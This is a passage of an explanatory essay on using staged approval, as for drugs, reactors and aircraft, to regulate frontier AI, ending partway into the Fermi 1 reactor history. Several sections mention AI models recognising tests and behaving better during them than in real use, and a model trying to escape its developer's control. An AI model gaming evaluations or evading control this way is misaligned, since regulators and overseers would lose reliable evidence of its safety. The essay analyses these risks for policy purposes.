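# Staged approval of drugs, nuclear plants and aircraft as models for AI

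## What staged approval is, and what it means to require understanding of an AI system

Staged approval is a way of regulating dangerous products in which the maker needs new permission, based on stronger evidence, before each increase in people's exposure to the product. A new medicine is tested on a few dozen volunteers and later on a few thousand patients before it reaches pharmacies. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs this system for drugs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft along broadly similar lines. A point that a maker may not pass without permission is usually called a gate. The maker bears the burden of proof at each gate, so a company that offers no evidence cannot proceed, even if the regulator has not shown that the product is dangerous.

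American drug makers did not always carry that burden. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft designs, describes the case that led to the change. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company released a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against strep infections. The company shipped 633 crates after its control laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, but nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. By the time nearly all of the FDA's inspectors and chemists had tracked down the remaining 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died. A 1938 law required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. Amendments in 1962 extended that to 180 days and required clinical trials for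 effectiveness as well as safety.

Several proposals would require staged approval for frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends the legality of such a scheme in the US and models it on the FDA, the NRC and the FAA.

### Why the evidence has to grow with the exposure

Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 2,000, and nobody knows this yet. The expected number of people harmed is the number exposed divided by 2,000. The chance of seeing at least one case among *n* people is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ.

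| People exposed | Expected number harmed | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.025 | about 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | about 78% |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000 | practically certain |

A trial of 50 people is nearly harmless, so a regulator can reasonably allow it on little evidence, but about 39 in 40 such trials would miss this danger. A trial of 3,000 will probably hurt one or two people, so it needs a stronger case, but it has a good chance of exposing the problem. A company that skipped it and went straight to ten million users would injure 5,000 people to learn the same thing.

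Even the larger trial misses the harm altogether about 22% of the time. A single case may also look like bad luck, especially if the same illness occurs in people who never used the product. That is one reason drug regulators keep monitoring products after approval (post-market surveillance) and can pull them from the market.

The arithmetic assumes that harm falls on users one at a time, in proportion to their number. That assumption suits pills better than some other products. If a single failure could hurt millions of people who never used the product, a trial with 50 users would no longer be a small risk.

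### Testing plus a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before some later activity, such as releasing a product. The regulator then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may carry out that activity, in whole or in part.

Each part strengthens the other. A regulator can dictate how firms test because firms need the results to win approval. The regulator also probably sets a higher bar than firms would set for themselves, so they test more than they otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell add that even a rich drug company has reason to behave well and protect its reputation with the agency, because it earns most from its newest products and will seek approval for another drug in a few years. They also note that most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

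Other kinds of regulation have one of these parts, or neither.

*Disclosure* requires a company to publish what it does and what it finds. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are mainly disclosure laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under a pure disclosure rule, a developer that publishes an alarming test result has complied and may release the model immediately.

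In an *audit*, an outsider checks the company's claims or controls. Six US companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Bad audit findings can embarrass a company or frighten its board, but they stop a release only if someone has the power to act on them.

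*Liability* works through the courts after harm has occurred. The prospect of paying damages may make a company careful, but the company doesn't need anyone's permission to go ahead. The system also depends on victims being able to prove what hurt them and on the defendant having enough money to pay.

These can be used together. Drug companies face lawsuits, factory inspections and reporting duties as well as the FDA's veto, and Carpenter and Ezell treat the mix as an open research question. They also list conditions that drug approval relies on, and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet.

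Two proposals would apply staged approval to AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requirements that tighten over time. A developer would first have to notify the government of a planned frontier training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a model. Later the developer might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it might need the regulator's approval before starting. *Certified Safe* would require approval from the start. The regulator would authorise the training run, agree with the developer during training on a list of requirements and an experiment for each, check the results afterwards, and then issue a document setting the conditions of legal use. Both schemes would regulate developers before a model exists, whereas drug law lets a chemist make a new molecule without asking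 the FDA.

### Behaviour, mechanism and process

A regulator at an approval stage can ask how the product behaves, how it works, or how the company made it. The answers are different kinds of evidence, and Massengill's elixir illustrates the differences.

Evidence of *behaviour* comes from trying the product and watching what happens. Massengill's laboratory did this badly, checking the elixir's taste and smell but not whether it was toxic. A proper drug trial provides far better evidence of the same kind. It can show that patients who took the drug lived longer even if nobody can say why. Testing that looks only at a system's outputs and ignores how the system produces them is called black-box testing. Much of the safety testing of AI models is black-box testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted outputs.

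Evidence of *mechanism* concerns internal causes, such as a drug's action in the body, a reactor's physics, or the computations inside an AI model. Anyone who knew what diethylene glycol does to people could have rejected the elixir from its recipe, without testing it on patients. Mechanistic understanding is useful because it supports conclusions about untested conditions, which a test result alone does not. But a plausible theory of how a drug works can be wrong and doesn't guarantee that the drug works, so claims about mechanism have to be justified by predictions that tests can check.

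Evidence of *process* shows how well a company controlled the way it made its product. Drug regulators inspect factories. Aviation law separates approval of a design from approval to manufacture copies of it. Software needs less of that second check because digital copies can be exact. For AI, the process that matters is training, so the relevant records cover what data went in, what behaviour the developer rewarded and who could alter the model afterwards. These records are most useful when people already know which methods tend to produce safe products, and they have had only a few years to learn this about AI.

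Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful training concerns process, looking inside the model concerns mechanism, and a requirement to hold it back is a gate.

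### Why developers do not understand their own models

An aircraft engineer can say what a part is for. Someone chose its shape and material for a reason, and when it fails, investigators can usually trace the failure to a choice.

A neural network is a collection of numbers, many billions of them in a frontier model, that together determine how the system turns an input into an output. Developers write the training program, pick the data and decide how to score the results. The program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the score. For a language model, the score at first measures how well the system predicts the next fragment of text; later it may measure how highly people or automatic checkers rate its answers. Engineers don't pick the individual numbers or write a rule for each thing the model ends up able to do. They can print out every number and still be unable to explain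 why the model gave one answer and not another. In this respect, developers are closer to plant breeders than to engineers, because they know how they produced the result and can see what it does, but much of how it works is obscure to them.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a training objective as simple as predicting text yields surprisingly broad abilities, and that dangerous ones can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Testers may never think to look for an ability they don't know exists.

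A second difficulty is that behavioural tests of AI can mislead, as Carpenter and Ezell warn. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, and training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use. A model might do this if it can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Pharmacology has no counterpart to this difficulty, because a molecule acts on the liver in the same way inside a trial and outside it.

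Interpretability research tries to supply the missing account of mechanism. In a typical study, researchers record the activity inside a network as it handles a piece of text and look for a pattern that goes with some concept or step of reasoning. Then they alter the pattern and see whether the output changes as they predicted, because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. When Carpenter and Ezell surveyed the field in 2024, researchers were often working on small models, and it was an open question whether newer methods could reveal anything valuable about the behaviour of large ones. The field moves fast, so that survey may be out of date. But a regulator still could not expect to receive a full account of a frontier model, of the sort an engineer could give of a jet engine.

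### What an understanding requirement would ask

An understanding requirement is a rule that makes permission depend on showing some degree of mechanistic understanding. It can be mild or very demanding.

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses all of 10,000 test requests for help making a dangerous pathogen, and its developer applies to release it. Under a weak requirement, the developer has to disclose what it does not know. For instance, it might have to state that it cannot tell whether the refusals come from something in the model that tracks danger, from the wording of the requests, or from signs that the requests are part of a test. Under a strong requirement, the developer has to explain what causes the behaviour that matters. It would have to identify the computation that produces the refusals, show that disabling it stops them, and give grounds for thinking that the same computation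 also operates on requests unlike those in the test.

A regulator could impose the weak form immediately. It would mainly keep people from concluding too much from the 10,000 refusals, but a developer could admit to understanding nothing about its model and still pass, unless that admission brought tighter limits on release. The strong form might block every release if it applied to everything a general-purpose model does. It would also reward developers for convincing explanations, whether or not they were true, unless outsiders could test them. The requirement could instead tighten by stages, like the rest of the evidence. Disclosure would be enough for a small release, while a mass release would need some tested explanation of the model's most dangerous behaviours.

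The best-known proposals for approving AI mostly do not require understanding of the system. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for mandatory third-party testing in four areas of risk (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), government power to block a release, security standards and prompt reporting of incidents. None of these measures requires a developer to explain how its model works. *Certified Safe* likewise ties each of its requirements to an experiment.

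### What is in dispute

People disagree about whether AI should need staged approval at all. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, wants an FDA-style approval system. The American Enterprise Institute's report would start with compulsory disclosure, on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) would rely by default on each industry's existing laws. Lorica also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough, even under more practical proposals such as evaluating internal models before they help build their successors. Amodei supported disclosure while the shape of the risks was unclear, but now supports binding rules on the grounds that it is clearer.

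Those who want approval gates, or something like them, disagree about what to copy. Amodei takes the FAA as the model for now, but says the most powerful systems may soon look more like weaponizable nuclear material. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would borrow from nuclear practice now, with official hazard levels and safeguards that tighten as the hazard rises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body like FINRA, through which American securities brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

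The remaining disagreement is over what a developer must show to pass. If good tests can find what is dangerous in a model, requiring understanding as well adds delay and expense for little gain. If they can't, a developer could pass every stage with a model whose worst behaviour nobody had seen, and the public would be told it was certified as safe.

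## The case for approving AI as drugs are approved

People who call for stronger regulation of AI cite drug approval more often than any other existing regime, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) by the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group. The FDA's requirements for understanding how a drug works vary more than the regime's admirers or critics tend to assume. The agency approves some drugs whose workings nobody can explain. For a few others it requires a reasonably good account of the mechanism, and since February 2026 it has been more willing to accept such an account in place of some of the testing.

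### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug company first tests a drug on cells and animals to learn what dose is poisonous, which organs it damages first and how quickly the body clears it. Before giving the drug to people, the company files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The application contains these results, a description of how the company makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that keeps a trial from starting or halts one already under way.

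FDA reviewers check more in later, larger trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General principles of the IND submission* (2011), they protect participants' safety and rights in every phase, and in phases 2 and 3 they also check the quality of the science. They can therefore put a trial on hold for being clearly unable to answer its own question in phase 2 or 3, but not in phase 1. In *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, the FDA recorded that one commenter objected that nobody can judge whether a trial is safe without judging its scientific merits. Several others wanted the agency to stop putting trials on hold for scientific flaws of this kind in any phase.

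The sizes below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation*.

| Phase | Usual number of people | What the company is trying to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers | What the drug does in the human body, how the body breaks it down, and which side effects appear as the dose rises |
| 2 | No more than several hundred patients | Whether the drug works against a particular disease, and its common short-term side effects |
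| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what doctors need to know to prescribe it |

Phase 1 must provide enough information to design a sound phase 2 trial, and phase 3 starts only after some sign that the drug works. Doctors watch the first volunteers closely, but phase 1 trials have occasionally killed people.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. The FDA estimates that about a third of drugs in phase 2 move on, as do 25 to 30% of those in phase 3. On those figures, fewer than one in ten drugs that enter phase 2 make it through phase 3. Companies usually have a biological reason to expect a drug to work before they spend money on trials. Some of the failures are commercial decisions, but the failure rate is still a reason to be wary of trusting a good theory.

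A company whose drug gets through phase 3 sends the FDA a large dossier of trial results and manufacturing data. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, from trials designed well enough to separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect, spontaneous recovery or biased assessment. Approval covers a stated use, such as treating a particular stage of a cancer, and comes with a label that sets out doses and risks. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not advertise it for them.

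After approval, the FDA can demand further trials, change the label or have the drug taken off the market. Companies must also report harm. A 1985 rule, which the agency explained in *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations Part 2*, gave them 15 working days to report any reaction that was serious and unexpected. The FDA singled out those reports because they were the most likely to reveal dangers the trials had missed.

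This structure took decades to build. The 1906 drug law only let the government inspect products already on sale and remove bad ones. Drug makers had to prove safety from 1938 and effectiveness from 1962.

Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new drugs for a median of almost 12 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one new safety problem after approval. The researchers counted 123 such events: 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent label warning), 59 FDA safety announcements and 3 withdrawals. For half of the affected drugs, the first event came more than four years after approval.

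Critics of the FDA can say that a third of approved drugs had dangers nobody had fully recognised, while defenders can answer that only three were bad enough to leave the market and that the FDA eventually warned people about the rest. The study can't show how many dangerous drugs the approval process kept out, because those drugs never reached the market. It does show that even an approval system with thousands of trial participants and well-understood statistics depends heavily on what happens after approval.

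The FDA is also weakest at that later stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. A company must complete its trials before it can sell a drug, but after approval it can earn revenue without finishing the promised research, and it has little to gain from a study that might reveal problems.

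### What the FDA asks about mechanism

None of the steps above requires the company to know why its drug works. Phase 1 includes studies of how the drug acts in the body, but the company can win approval even if those studies don't explain its effect.

The label of a prescription drug must summarise what researchers have established about the drug's mechanism of action at each level, from the receptor on a cell to the whole body. If they don't know the mechanism, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the label to state that, as the label does for lithium, which psychiatrists have used for decades to treat bipolar disorder. The FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) warns companies against making speculative claims about untested mechanisms or suggesting without support that a mechanism makes their drug better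 than a rival's.

This is the weak understanding requirement in practice, under which developers disclose what they don't understand. It places very little burden on them and has never kept a useful drug from patients. But it also gives companies little reason to find the answer, since they can enter "unknown".

The strong form exists too, for an unusual group of products. Nobody can ethically infect volunteers with smallpox or expose them to nerve gas to see whether a treatment saves them, and real attacks are (fortunately) too rare to study. In 2002 the FDA created the Animal Rule for these cases. Under it, a company can prove effectiveness with animal studies alone, on conditions set out in the FDA's *Animal Rule Information*:

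- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does its damage and how the product prevents or substantially reduces it.
- The product works in more than one species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that researchers have characterised well enough for that purpose.
- The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
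- Data on how the product behaves in animals and in humans allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

The company must still show that the product is safe in people. It must also plan to study the product in victims if an emergency makes that possible, and tell patients on the label that the evidence of effectiveness came from animals. The FDA lists 19 approvals under the rule between 2003 and 2024, several of them new uses for familiar antibiotics such as ciprofloxacin.

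Scientists need to understand how a disease and a drug work before they can apply animal test results to people. A monkey's survival of anthrax after treatment is evidence about people only if the disease and the drug work the same way in both.

AI testers face the same gap between what they can try and what they want to know. A regulator can't give a model to a terrorist group to see whether an attack succeeds, or let a model try to escape its developer's control when escape would have real consequences. Testers instead use stand-ins, such as a simulated computer network or a harmless version of a dangerous laboratory task. Someone then has to justify drawing conclusions about the real situation from those results.

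But an Animal Rule for AI would have to rely more on an understanding of mechanism than the FDA ever has. Under the FDA's rule, companies can't test in humans whether a product works, but they still test its safety in humans. With a frontier model, safety is the hardest claim to test directly. AI researchers also have no equivalent of a well-characterised species. They could experiment on smaller or older models, but they'd first have to show that these predict how the new one behaves.

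### When an explanation can replace a trial

Until 2026 the FDA's default was to ask for two pivotal trials, the large controlled trials on which an approval mainly rests. On 18 February the commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, announced a new default of one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which can include evidence about mechanism. Their argument in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) is partly statistical. A trial can favour a useless drug by luck, and with the usual threshold this happens 250 times in 10,000 (2.5%). If the company has to succeed twice, the chance falls to about 6 in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025). They accept that requiring two trials was good protection when biologists knew less and companies might be testing inert substances, but they think modern companies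 usually know much more about what their molecule does.

Whether they are right depends on what share of the drugs that enter pivotal trials work. Suppose that 90% of working drugs pass their trials and 2.5% of useless ones do.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 35% | about 1.4% |
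| 30% | about 6% | about 0.2% |
| 70% | about 1.2% | about 0.03% |

Of 1,000 drugs in the top row, 50 work. Of those, 45 pass one trial, but so do about 24 of the 950 that don't work, so roughly a third of the drugs that pass are flukes. Requiring a second trial removes nearly all of the flukes. In the bottom row, one trial does about as well as two do in the top row.

Knowledge of a drug's mechanism can replace a trial if it reliably picks out a group of drugs in which 70% work from a larger group in which 5% do. If the theory is no better than a hunch, the drug stays in the top row and dropping the second trial is a serious mistake. Prasad and Makary's best example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Scientists understood its mechanism very well, and it worked so well that the fall in deaths later showed up in national cancer statistics. But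 imatinib is a famous success, and a fair test of the policy would also have to include the drugs that failed despite equally elegant explanations.

The two officials anticipated the complaint that they were lowering standards. They replied that under the two-trial default the FDA had approved numerous drugs that later proved unsafe or ineffective, and that even four trials prove little if the comparison treatment is out of date. Both points are true, but neither shows that the FDA would approve no more bad drugs by requiring one trial instead of two, and the officials gave no figures on that. Their more interesting reply was that reviewers with only one trial to read would scrutinise it harder.

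*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. According to BioSpace's *It's Official*, the change also pushed out at least one high-ranking official. Part of the shift had already happened in practice. The law has allowed approval on one trial with supporting evidence since 1997, and more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had just one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

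The policy is now in a draft guidance document of June 2026, which is more cautious than the February article. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from trials of related products or in related diseases, with the drug's mechanism as one of several other sources. The weaker or more indirect the confirmatory evidence, the more persuasive the single trial has to be. The draft also follows the logic of the table above, in that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a drug that looked unlikely to work before the trial, while a looser one may do if there was strong reason to expect success. The FDA took comments until 22 September 2026. Such guidance tells companies how the agency interprets the law but doesn't change it.

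A second policy gives mechanism a larger role. Some genetic diseases are so rare, or vary so much between patients, that a company could never recruit enough people for a randomised trial. For treatments made for one patient or a handful, Prasad and Makary proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway in a 2025 article, and the FDA issued draft guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The 2025 article set five criteria. Scientists must know the specific biological abnormality behind the disease, and the treatment must act on it. They need good records of what happens to patients without treatment, for comparison. They also need evidence that the treatment hit its target, for instance that it edited the faulty gene, and the patient must get better.

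The model case is KJ, an infant born in Philadelphia in 2024 without a working copy of a liver enzyme called CPS1. Ammonia builds up in the blood of children with this condition, and about half of those with the severe form die in infancy. *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (Musunuru et al., 2025) describes how doctors and scientists designed a gene editor to correct a single letter of KJ's DNA. They built the editor and tested it in cells and animals in about six months, and gave the first infusion when KJ was around seven months old. Over the next seven weeks KJ could eat more protein, and the doctors halved the dose of a drug that removes the waste products behind the ammonia. They judged a liver biopsy too risky, so they had only indirect evidence that the editor had corrected the DNA in KJ's liver.

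No trial could have tested that treatment on other people first, because it was made for KJ's mutation. Knowledge of the disease's cause, along with tests on cells and animals, justified the first dose. Even so, the fifth criterion is about outcomes, so if scientists correct a patient's gene perfectly but the patient is no better, that does not count as a success.

Makary and Prasad had both left their posts by June 2026, but the FDA has continued to change how it reviews treatments. *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products* (RAPS) describes a plan to let developers study several variants of a gene-editing product under one trial application. In October the agency announced a new framework for reviewing rare disease drugs, which Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, presents as part of a wider reset. *FDA unveils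 guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) reports that two weeks later the agency added an approval framework for gene therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease.

A frontier model would almost certainly not qualify for lighter testing under rules like these. Prasad and Makary reserve the right to demand more trials for any drug with a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", which fairly describes a general-purpose AI system. The criteria for KJ's treatment fit AI research better at a smaller scale. A developer that traced one dangerous behaviour to its cause and removed it would have useful evidence about that behaviour, but the rest of the model would remain unexplained.

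### Why some people want an FDA for AI

At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment". He argued that someone outside the company should look at a product before it reaches 100 million people. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, with specific tests that a model must pass before release.

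The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, set out the fullest version of the proposal in *Safe before sale* (2023). Its researchers interviewed 20 experts and compared large general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. They concluded that the models were at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. They added that thousands of other products might depend on a single model, in which case a flaw in the model can spread to every product built on it.

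The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends requiring approval for the model itself, and further approval for high-risk uses such as medicine. Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs, document their data, submit to outside audits and perhaps test the model in controlled real-world conditions. After release, the regulator could compel developers to restrict or retire a harmful model. The institute considers it very important that the burden of proof stay with developers, because a regulator that had to prove danger would depend on information the developers control.

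The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator's power and a company's wish to comply are both greatest just before a product goes on sale. Big technology companies can treat a fine as an ordinary business cost, but no company can ignore being unable to sell its product. The low completion rate for promised drug studies supports the argument about timing.

AI Now's most original argument is that requiring approval would produce knowledge about how AI systems work. It borrows from Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Research into a product's flaws is expensive and tends to help competitors, patients and plaintiffs more than the company that pays for it, so a company left alone will do too little. When companies must do the research before they can sell anything, they do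 it, and a profession develops to design and check the studies. In AI Now's view, AI systems are poorly understood today, perhaps even by their developers, partly because companies can sell them without doing such research.

If this is right, AI Now has a reply to critics who say regulators can't demand an understanding of AI because the science isn't ready. It would say that the science has lagged because nobody has demanded it. The institute wants rules that make developers explain how a system works, what problem it solves and where it fails. It also wants evidence of benefit. AI policy has concentrated on harm, but nobody can weigh a risk against a benefit that the company has asserted without evidence.

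The history supports part of this. The 1962 amendments forced companies to find out whether their drugs worked, but not how, which is why a label can still list the mechanism as unknown. Approval requirements produce the kind of knowledge needed to meet them. Regulation was also not the only source of that knowledge. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and that cancer researchers did much to shape the system of phases. The agency could require good trials because scientists were learning how to run them.

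The FDA's new policies suggest a better way to use the incentive. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. If good evidence about mechanism can spare a company a second trial, the company has that much more reason to look for such evidence. An AI regulator could similarly offer faster or wider release to a developer that can explain a dangerous behaviour and prove the explanation by predicting new results. The regulator would also have to adopt the label rule's ban on speculation, or developers would compete to give the most persuasive explanation, whether or not they had evidence for it.

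Evidence about mechanism might even be more useful in AI than in medicine. The fall from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000 holds only if the two trials' errors are independent. In drug trials they usually are, because they come from separate chance variation. But if an AI model can recognise behavioural tests and behaves better during them, it could pass two tests for the same reason, and the second pass would give the regulator almost no new information. Evidence from inside the model could catch this error, provided that evidence doesn't also depend on how the model behaves.

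### Does AI meet the conditions that drug approval depends on?

The FDA's system works because of certain features of drugs and drug companies, which its supporters seldom mention. Carpenter and Ezell describe these features and ask how far each applies to frontier AI.

Drug regulators know what they are approving because a molecule has a fixed structure, and doctors can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who take it. An AI model's developer or a customer, however, can train it further, connect it to new tools or build it into a larger system, and any of these may change the risk. It is then unclear what an approval covers, or whether a report of harm from one version applies to another. The problem is manageable when the developer runs the model on its own computers and controls every change, but much worse when it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model),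 because anyone can then alter a copy.

Drug regulators also know whom they are regulating. Clinical trials are so expensive, and patents so valuable, that the companies involved are easy to identify. AI developers look easier to identify now than they did when Carpenter and Ezell were writing in 2024. Carpenter and Ezell weren't sure whether the industry would settle into a few large companies, but the White House accord of September 2026 covered much of the American frontier with only six signatures. Far more companies use AI than train it, though, and those that use it often lack the access or expertise to test it.

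A bigger difficulty is that drug approval relies on knowing which harms to look for. Toxicologists have a good idea of where a new drug might do harm. Drugs often damage the liver, for example, and doctors know how to measure the damage, how likely it is to progress and how it will affect the patient. The list of possible harms is long but familiar, and trials are big enough to estimate the probability of many of them.

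People can name some disasters that frontier AI might cause but can't give them reliable probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They consider this uncertainty about the risks, together with the difficulty of enforcing the rules, perhaps the greatest obstacle to copying the FDA.

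Supporters of an approval gate can reply that a regulator doesn't need a full list of harms to refuse a model that fails on one of them, and it is already widely agreed that cyberattacks and biological weapons belong on the list. A gate limited to a few named dangers could work reasonably well, but it wouldn't justify telling the public that a model is safe in the way that people take an approved medicine to be safe.

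The two institutes disagree about this problem. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods suit particular applications, where a regulator can ask whether a tool does its job. It warns that these methods may be unworkable for the underlying models, because no one can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose system might do, and suggests looking to financial regulation for such models. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow settings, but still wants an approval stage for the model itself, because a flaw there can spread most widely.

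Whether regulators should approve applications or the models behind them probably depends on the harm. A tool that reads X-rays has a stated use, so a regulator can test it much as the FDA tests a device. But no company would have submitted for approval a use such as helping someone with a pathogen, so a regulator that wants to stop a general assistant from doing that has to examine the model.

Drug regulators can also see the testing. A company must register its drug with the FDA before trying it on people, and the trial involves hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians. A large trial is hard to hide, although companies still leave many results unreported. An AI developer can test its model privately in an afternoon, choose what to record, and send the regulator the best results. If a test misses a certain danger 10% of the time, a developer that runs 20 independent versions of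 it has an 88% chance that at least one will miss the danger (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Lawmakers could fix much of this by making developers register each test before running it and hand over every result, or by having outsiders do the testing. This would take many people, however. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

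It is hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale because doctors won't prescribe it, insurers won't pay for it and the police may investigate. AI faces few such barriers. Large training runs need huge data centres, so the companies that rent out computing power could report them, but smaller projects and modified copies of published models would be much harder to find.

Carpenter and Ezell also expect common international rules to be far more important for AI than for medicine. If one country approves a bad drug, most of the victims will be people who take it there, but a dangerous model released in one country can do harm in every country. They don't assume that strict countries would lose out to lax ones. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, and Europe later tightened its rules.

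None of these gaps has to be permanent. Carpenter and Ezell stress that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and suggest that registration, reporting rules and better tests could prepare the ground for an AI approval system. They also see a flaw in this gradual approach. The FDA gained its powers over time, partly in response to disasters such as the sulfanilamide deaths, which stopped once inspectors had tracked down the remaining bottles. The worst accidents people fear from AI might leave nobody able to pass new laws in response.

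## The case for licensing AI as nuclear plants are licensed

Drug regulators gained most of their powers after people had died, but the United States wrote rules for private reactors before any private utility had a large one running. Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, issued licensing rules known as Part 50 in 1956. The AEC therefore had to judge unbuilt designs with safety questions that nobody could yet answer. It let companies start building while some of those questions were open, but they had to answer them before running the reactor. This rule deals with what an applicant doesn't know more directly than any other part of the three regimes.

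### Building with questions open

A company that uses Part 50 needs a construction permit and later an operating licence. Both steps are in the statute: under the U.S. Code's *Construction permits and operating licenses*, a successful applicant first receives a construction permit. The design need not be finished at that point. Section 50.35 of the regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, allows a permit on incomplete information if the regulator makes these findings:

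- The applicant has described the design and identified the main features that protect the public.
- The missing information can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in the final safety analysis report.
- The applicant has described any safety feature that still needs research, and will run a research programme "reasonably designed to resolve any safety questions" about it.
- There is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the latest date for completing construction, and that the plant can operate at that site without undue risk to the public.

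The construction permit does not approve the safety of any part of the design unless the company asks for that approval and gets it. The regulator can demand progress reports on the research until the plant is ready to be licensed to run. To run the plant, the company must submit the complete safety analysis, and the regulator must find reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public.

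A company can get a permit without knowing everything, provided it says what it doesn't know and has a credible plan to find out. The "reasonable assurance" standard has no numerical definition, which leaves much to the regulator's judgement.

### Fermi 1

The first serious test of this approach was Fermi 1, a reactor planned for the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and manufacturers, applied to build it in January 1956. It would be a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, and liquid sodium would cool it. Engineers had little experience with such reactors, and two months earlier a small experimental breeder in Idaho, EBR-I, had partly melted during a test. Its power tended to rise as it heated up, and physicists could not yet fully explain why.

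In June the AEC's own expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC issued a provisional permit in August anyway. Three unions challenged it, including the United Auto Workers, which had many members in the area. In 1960 an appeals court agreed that the AEC had to make a full finding of safety before construction began.

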